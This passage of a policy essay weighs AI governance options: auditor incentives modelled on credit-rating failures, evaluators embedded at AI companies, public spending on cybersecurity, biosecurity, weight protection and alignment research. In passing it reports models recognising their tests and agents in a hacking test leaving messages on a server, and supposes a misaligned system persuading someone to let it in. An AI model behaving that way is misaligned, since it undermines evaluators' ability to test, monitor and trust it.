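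Business groups object that California is moving too early. BSA, a software trade association, told MLex (2026) that standards are still developing nationally and internationally, and that separate Californian rules will fragment them. Congress could settle this by passing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require outside audits and override state laws on the same subjects, but the bill has been stalled since July. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own only if the federal one requires audits at least as strict, so a weaker federal rule would not automatically replace the Illinois rule.

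### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

In all four schemes, the developer pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and a bank that expected a poor rating could go to another agency. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83 percent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

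The Illinois and California laws forbid payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but an auditor may still worry about losing future contracts. Suppose that an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and could keep the work for five more years. If a damning report has a 60 percent chance of losing it the client, honesty costs it $30 million on average. If hiding the problem has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, honesty is more profitable only if discovery would cost the auditor more than $300 million. The Illinois law sets no penalty for the auditor, so any deterrent has to come from the risk to its reputation and from other laws.

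Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit the private regulators and take away the licences of bad ones. That should work for fraud, because a regulator whose clients approve too many fraudulent transactions will soon have a poor record, but catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient regulator quickly. If a strict regulator's clients have a 0.5 percent chance of causing one each year and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2 percent chance, the lenient regulator still has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record after five years. Officials who judged by results would renew both licences. To do better, they would have to judge the regulators' technical methods, which the scheme was supposed to spare them.

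Competition may even make the problem worse. In a 2011 study, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch took business from the two larger rating agencies, ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Competition helps when the customer wants a good product, but a developer may only want a certificate. The economist Lawrence White partly blames the state for the ratings failure, because financial rules had required banks and pension funds to hold highly rated bonds. Bond sellers therefore needed ratings whether or not investors trusted them. A law that requires an audit, or rewards a certificate with legal protection, creates the same kind of demand.

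### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wants every frontier company to host outside evaluators, and Anthropic has promised to start without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's evaluators would have ongoing access much like its employees'. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. Such access could matter a great deal when models recognise many of their tests, because people inside the company can look at what a model does outside tests. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have asked why agents in a hacking test were leaving messages on a server.

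In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the promise is worth little unless the government enforces it. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose ruinous fines. He also argues that pay will be a problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that hid enormous debts. He also quotes a critic of METR who says that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

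The argument about penalties is stronger than the one about pay. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell Anthropic, and perhaps the public, but can't stop anything. Nuclear power also supports Karpf, since a licensing agency has always backed the operators' private inspectors. The argument about pay applies just as well to government supervisors, whom AI companies could also hire away. And supervisors who can impose penalties may not use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had found many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them.

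On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for the companies to set up internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

It might still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. A developer that advertised its outside auditor and then ignored that auditor might face a similar case. However, the commission answers to the president who arranged the accord, and the government's treatment of Anthropic gives companies reason to doubt that it would enforce promises evenly.

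### Changing who chooses the verifier

The most obvious remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The auditor in the earlier example may have several reasons to be honest.

| Arrangement | Chance that a damning report loses the client | Chance that a cover-up comes to light | What discovery must cost for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses | 60% | 10% | More than $300 million |
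| The developer chooses, and the state rechecks some audits | 60% | 50% | More than $60 million |
| The state assigns auditors at random | 0% | 10% | Anything at all |

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the arithmetic. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so rechecking would probably work less well for AI, though random assignment doesn't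 depend on measurement in the same way.

Insurers could choose the verifiers instead. Fire insurers financed the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, because they paid for the fires those goods caused. An insurer that covers a developer has a similar reason to want an accurate report, but only for losses up to its policy limit.

Employment rules could slow the movement of staff from auditors to the companies they audit. The earliest version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The version that passed bars individuals from seeking such a job only during the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. This is a small example of the corrosive capture that safety advocates fear, unless legislators concluded that nobody would agree to audit AI companies under the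 stricter rule.

Each of these remedies gives up some of what sceptics like about private verification. A developer that can leave a verifier over pointless demands can also leave over justified ones, and nobody has found a way to allow only the first kind of exit. Random assignment also requires a government office to decide which verifiers belong in the pool. A president could use that office to reward a friendly company or punish a hostile one, although a lottery among many approved firms leaves him less room to do so than an approval agency would.

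Sceptics who prefer the remedy to a regulatory agency also have to explain how it would become law. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and issuers still choose who rates them. Olson's logic explains this well, since a few agencies and banks had a great deal at stake and millions of investors had a little each. Any AI law that takes the choice of auditor away from developers will face the same imbalance. The audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028, so its legislators have some time to try to pass such a law.

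## Public spending on security and safety research

Lawsuits, insurance and audits all require something of AI developers. A government could instead leave developers alone and spend public money on protecting everyone else. Regulation sceptics have good reasons to like this idea, because officials who pay for better computer security don't have to judge AI models, and no company has to wait for their permission.

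According to AHI, an educational institute in New York State, Dean Ball complained in 2024 that classical liberals warn against early regulation so often that they can seem to think there is nothing else to do. He wanted the federal government to play a limited but important role in preparing society for AI.

For public spending, *C* in the formula for judging a rule is mostly the money spent, and *s*, the danger that the policy adds, is usually small. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a $10 billion programme is worth funding as long as it lowers the chance of one by more than 0.01 percentage points. But any contractor can make this argument for any programme, so the dispute is mostly about whether the money would reduce the risk.

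| Spending | Danger it reduces | Does it work without the developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum cryptography | Codebreaking by quantum computers | Yes |
| Screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks | Engineered pandemics | Yes |
| Finding and patching software flaws | Hacking by people or AI agents | Mostly, though the strongest models find the most flaws |
| Protecting model weights | Theft of a model | No |
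| Alignment research | Misalignment | Outsiders can do some of it, but developers have to use the results |

### Ball's test for acting early

Ball thinks a democratic government should normally react to problems instead of anticipating them. He told 80,000 Hours that he makes an exception when people can define a threat precisely and engineers know how to fix it. His main example is post-quantum cryptography.

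Most secure communication relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time but that a large quantum computer could. *Q-Day and the international legal order* (2026) describes the result as mass exposure of diplomatic, military, financial and personal data. The remedy is to switch to codes based on problems that are also hard for quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished its first standards for such codes in August 2024, and *Quantum needs smarter legal control plane* expects them to anchor what federal agencies buy. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving most federal systems to the new codes would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Waiting for the first large quantum computer before switching would be a mistake, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

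Public spending on security protects people only if others spend too. The United States, China and the European Union are each following their own strategy, and a bank that has upgraded its security still exchanges data with banks that haven't.

Ball contrasts this with continual learning, an AI system's ability to learn new skills while in use. Developers might achieve it by giving a model a much longer working memory, which he thinks would not much change how to govern it. Or they might let the model rewrite itself as it learns, which would pose quite different risks. He doesn't want the law to assume either approach.

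Ball's test is sensible for deciding when to impose a remedy, but it doesn't work well for research. When NIST asked for candidate codes in 2016, nobody knew which would prove secure. In 2022, two mathematicians broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The government was paying people to look for a remedy years before it had one, so Ball's best example also supports spending on alignment, where no remedy exists yet.

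### Patching software and stopping pathogens

Ball considers cybersecurity and biosecurity similar to his model case but less sharply defined. In both, governments can buy something useful today.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152.

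Even if patches cost little, defenders may remain vulnerable, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 dangerous flaws, and the hospital has an independent 99 percent chance of fixing each one before an attacker uses it. The chance that it fixes all of them in time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the chance for each flaw rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of fixing them all rises to about 90 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes only when the defence is nearly complete, and hospitals are slow to install patches. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 crippled parts of Britain's health service two months after Microsoft had released a patch. It exploited a Windows flaw that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had found and kept for its own spying, until someone stole the agency's tools and published them. A government that pays for defence but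 also uses flaws to attack has a reason to leave some of them open.

Biological defence starts with the companies that make DNA to order, which can check each order against known dangerous sequences. A government can require or subsidise these checks without regulating AI developers. The checks would hinder a misaligned AI system as much as a terrorist using a chatbot, provided both have to buy DNA from a company that runs them.

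Later defences limit the spread. Suppose each person who catches a new virus infects three others. If better ventilation halves that to 1.5, and 60 percent of infected people follow advice that cuts their own spread by two thirds, the figure falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. The advice alone would reduce it only to 1.8, and one case would lead to about 350 new cases in the tenth round of infection.

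### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned measures like these into a general policy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that people should accelerate the second kind. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

His most interesting claim is that defence can replace coercion. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and if computers are secure, police have less reason to invade privacy in search of hackers. He thinks Switzerland was able to devolve so much power partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. This is a strong argument for a public-choice sceptic, since good defences reduce the demand for powers that officials might abuse.

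*Beyond Defensive Technology* points out that an older form of the idea, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues, called for delaying risky technologies as well as advancing protective ones, whereas Buterin emphasises the protective ones. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, explains why delay may matter too. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. People could defend against some of them if they built the defence in time. Others, such as a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and hard to stop, might defeat any defence, and then the only protection would be never to develop the technology. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. He adds that markets fail to supply some kinds of safety, and that an AI system that obeyed its user perfectly would still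 be dangerous if the user belonged to a doomsday cult.

In biology, attackers may already have the advantage over defenders. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Amodei on this asymmetry, though he thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

The objection Buterin himself took most seriously came from safety advocates, who told him that his plan might work over half a century but not if superintelligence was about six years away. In *d/acc* (2025) he accepts the point and sets out what he would support in that case, starting with liability. He suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks on the way to a catastrophe, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines.

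If that weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would contain a part that stops it unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. The approvals would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own military, and he considers militaries the most likely source of disaster. Ruling out exemptions would also remove most of what lobbyists would want. But any of the three bodies could stop all these chips by refusing to sign. Buterin sees the scheme as a way to gain time for defences, since he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

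### Budgets and lobbies

Spending on defence attracts the same interests as regulation does. The New York Times found in 2021 that, for most of the 2010s, the United States spent nearly half the budget of its emergency medical stockpile on anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. The stockpile ran short of masks when COVID-19 arrived. Olson would have predicted this, because Emergent had a great deal to gain from each contract, while the people who would need masks were a large group that didn't know it yet.

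Politicians can also cut useful programmes. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. The Trump administration also proposed cutting $491 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and local governments. Senate appropriators suggested about $2.68 billion for the agency in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is less than the roughly $2.9 billion Congress gave it for 2024, although AI has since made hacking much easier.

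| Who | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate appropriators, November 2026 | $2.68 billion for one year (proposed) | CISA |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, with no schedule | Curing diseases and making society resilient to AI |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash | Finding flaws in important software |
| Britain's AI Security Institute and partners, July 2025 | £15 million | Alignment research |

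The developers' contributions are useful but also serve their own interests. Credits cost Anthropic less than their listed price, and the companies that receive them get used to working with its models. Developers rarely publish what they spend on their own safety research, so outsiders cannot add up the total.

Buterin has tried to design funding that insiders can't steer. In quadratic funding, each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a common pool pays whatever the donors didn't. A hundred people who give $1 each bring their project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings only $100. This favours things that many people value over things that one rich backer wants. But he found that popularity decided the results, so visible apps won money and obscure software that everyone depends on got none. He also found that expert panels favoured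 people they knew. His latest version asks jurors only small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and uses competing AI models to fill in the rest, though someone still has to choose the jurors.

Still, spending captured by special interests is usually less harmful than captured regulation. Emergent's contracts wasted money and crowded out spending on masks, but they didn't prohibit anyone from making masks. A bad licensing rule can keep out the companies that would have solved the problem.

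Public spending on security and safety research can add to the dangers it is meant to reduce. Buterin notes that several governments funded research that made viruses more infectious, and that this may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, although the pandemic's origin remains disputed.

### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards, so one theft could undo years of the developer's safety work. Public spending can prevent this only if it helps secure the developer's own computers, where the weights are stored.

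Developers already have some reason to protect their models from theft. Suppose better security would cost a company $3 billion a year, mostly by slowing its staff down, and would cut the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $20 billion in lost business and everyone else $200 billion in damage, the change would save the company an average of only $1 billion a year, so it wouldn't make it, though society as a whole would save $11 billion. The government could pay the company a little over $2 billion a year to make the change, or order it to do so. A subsidy fits the sceptics' preference for spending over regulation, but it gives public money to some of the richest companies in the world, and inspectors would still have to check what it bought.

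Wiblin prefers a legal requirement for companies. He says it seems entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He suggests that the Congress elected in November 2026 make companies secure their weights before they train more powerful models, and thinks such measures might win 70 or more Senate votes, enough to override a veto.

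This is ex ante regulation, and possibly very strict. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet protect its weights from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take years and need help from national-security agencies. If Congress meant protection at that level, the law would amount to a long pause in frontier training. If it meant something weaker, officials would have to decide which security measures were sufficient. Some supporters of weight security would welcome such a pause, but a sceptic who votes for the law to prevent spying should know which level of protection it requires.

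The bills that members have introduced are gentler. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. It would have NIST and the industry write voluntary standards for using AI to defend infrastructure and for preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation copies a model's abilities without touching its weights, so the bill wouldn't stop theft of the weights. NIST would have to publish the defence standards within a year of setting up a roundtable with industry. The bill sets no deadline for the distillation standards, and it lapses when the old Congress ends in January.

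Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks voluntary measures are too weak. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous hacking or weapons abilities and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model, much as drug companies could under the 1938 drug law. Even if the review worked perfectly, it would not address the theft of an unreleased model's weights.

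Congress is also considering tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues say some members want to include them in the year-end defence bill. Thieves need chips to run a stolen model, so these limits would make theft less valuable while restricting chip makers rather than AI developers.

### Aschenbrenner's alignment programme

The defences described so far would do little against a misaligned system more capable than the people defending themselves. Good patches might slow it down, but it could find flaws faster than people fixed them, or persuade someone to let it in. Protection from that danger depends on alignment research.

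In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner replied to Cowen's essay on the unpredictability of AI by proposing a large research effort. He pointed out that Cowen had been equally sure that nobody could predict AI progress, and that many of the people who did predict it now worried about controlling the result. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 percent over 20 years. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and thought a six-month pause would achieve little because researchers weren't ready to use the time.

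Aschenbrenner compared AI to the pandemic, when some people wanted permanent lockdowns and others wanted to let the virus spread. He thought the better answer was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and take voluntary precautions in the meantime. For AI, he wanted a programme like Operation Warp Speed, which paid American companies to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before trials had finished. He imagined billion-dollar efforts by the best researchers, with private money if necessary, since he thought the government was dysfunctional.

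As a voluntary precaution, developers would promise not to release a model that outside auditors found capable of catastrophic damage until it passed safety checks. He distrusted the officials who would have written regulations at the time, but he allowed that governments might later adopt the auditors' procedures if a reckless company refused to follow them and frightening demonstrations had shown the danger.

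Under Operation Warp Speed, the government could promise to buy any vaccine that passed its trials, because a trial shows whether a vaccine works. Alignment has no equivalent trial, particularly now that models can detect many of their tests, so a government would have to pay for promising work instead of proven results. That makes it easier for fashionable laboratories or well-connected contractors to win the money. The research can still be valuable, since the government also pays for cancer research without knowing which projects will succeed.

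Developers also have to use what the researchers find. The training method that Christiano helped to invent began as alignment research, and companies adopted it because it made chatbots more pleasant to use. It may have sped up the development of dangerous models by making AI more profitable. Competition would discourage companies from adopting a method that made a model safer but a fifth slower, just as it discourages other precautions, and public money alone wouldn't change that.

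The private version of his plan has a poor record. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new superintelligence alignment team, which Aschenbrenner joined. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never received that share. Outside testers did become part of the industry, but OpenAI released Astra without their assurance that it was safe. The frightening demonstration came in July 2026 at Hugging Face, and by the end of November Congress had not made any test compulsory.

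Britain's £15 million for alignment is less than a thousandth of the $25 billion that Scott Alexander expected OpenAI's next big model to cost. Governments could raise it a hundredfold without a noticeable tax increase. Safety advocates would mostly support that. Wiblin wants Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing office, through bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill. But he doesn't think such measures are enough, and at a minimum wants to slow the race while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work.

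His argument depends on how much of the research can be sped up with more money. Suppose the remaining work needs 20,000 months of researchers' time, plus 12 months of experiments that have to be done one after another. A thousand researchers would finish in 32 months and four thousand in 17, but adding more could never bring the total below 12. If superintelligence arrives within a year, as Christiano thinks possible, and the research takes longer, the extra spending would help only if someone also delayed the developers.
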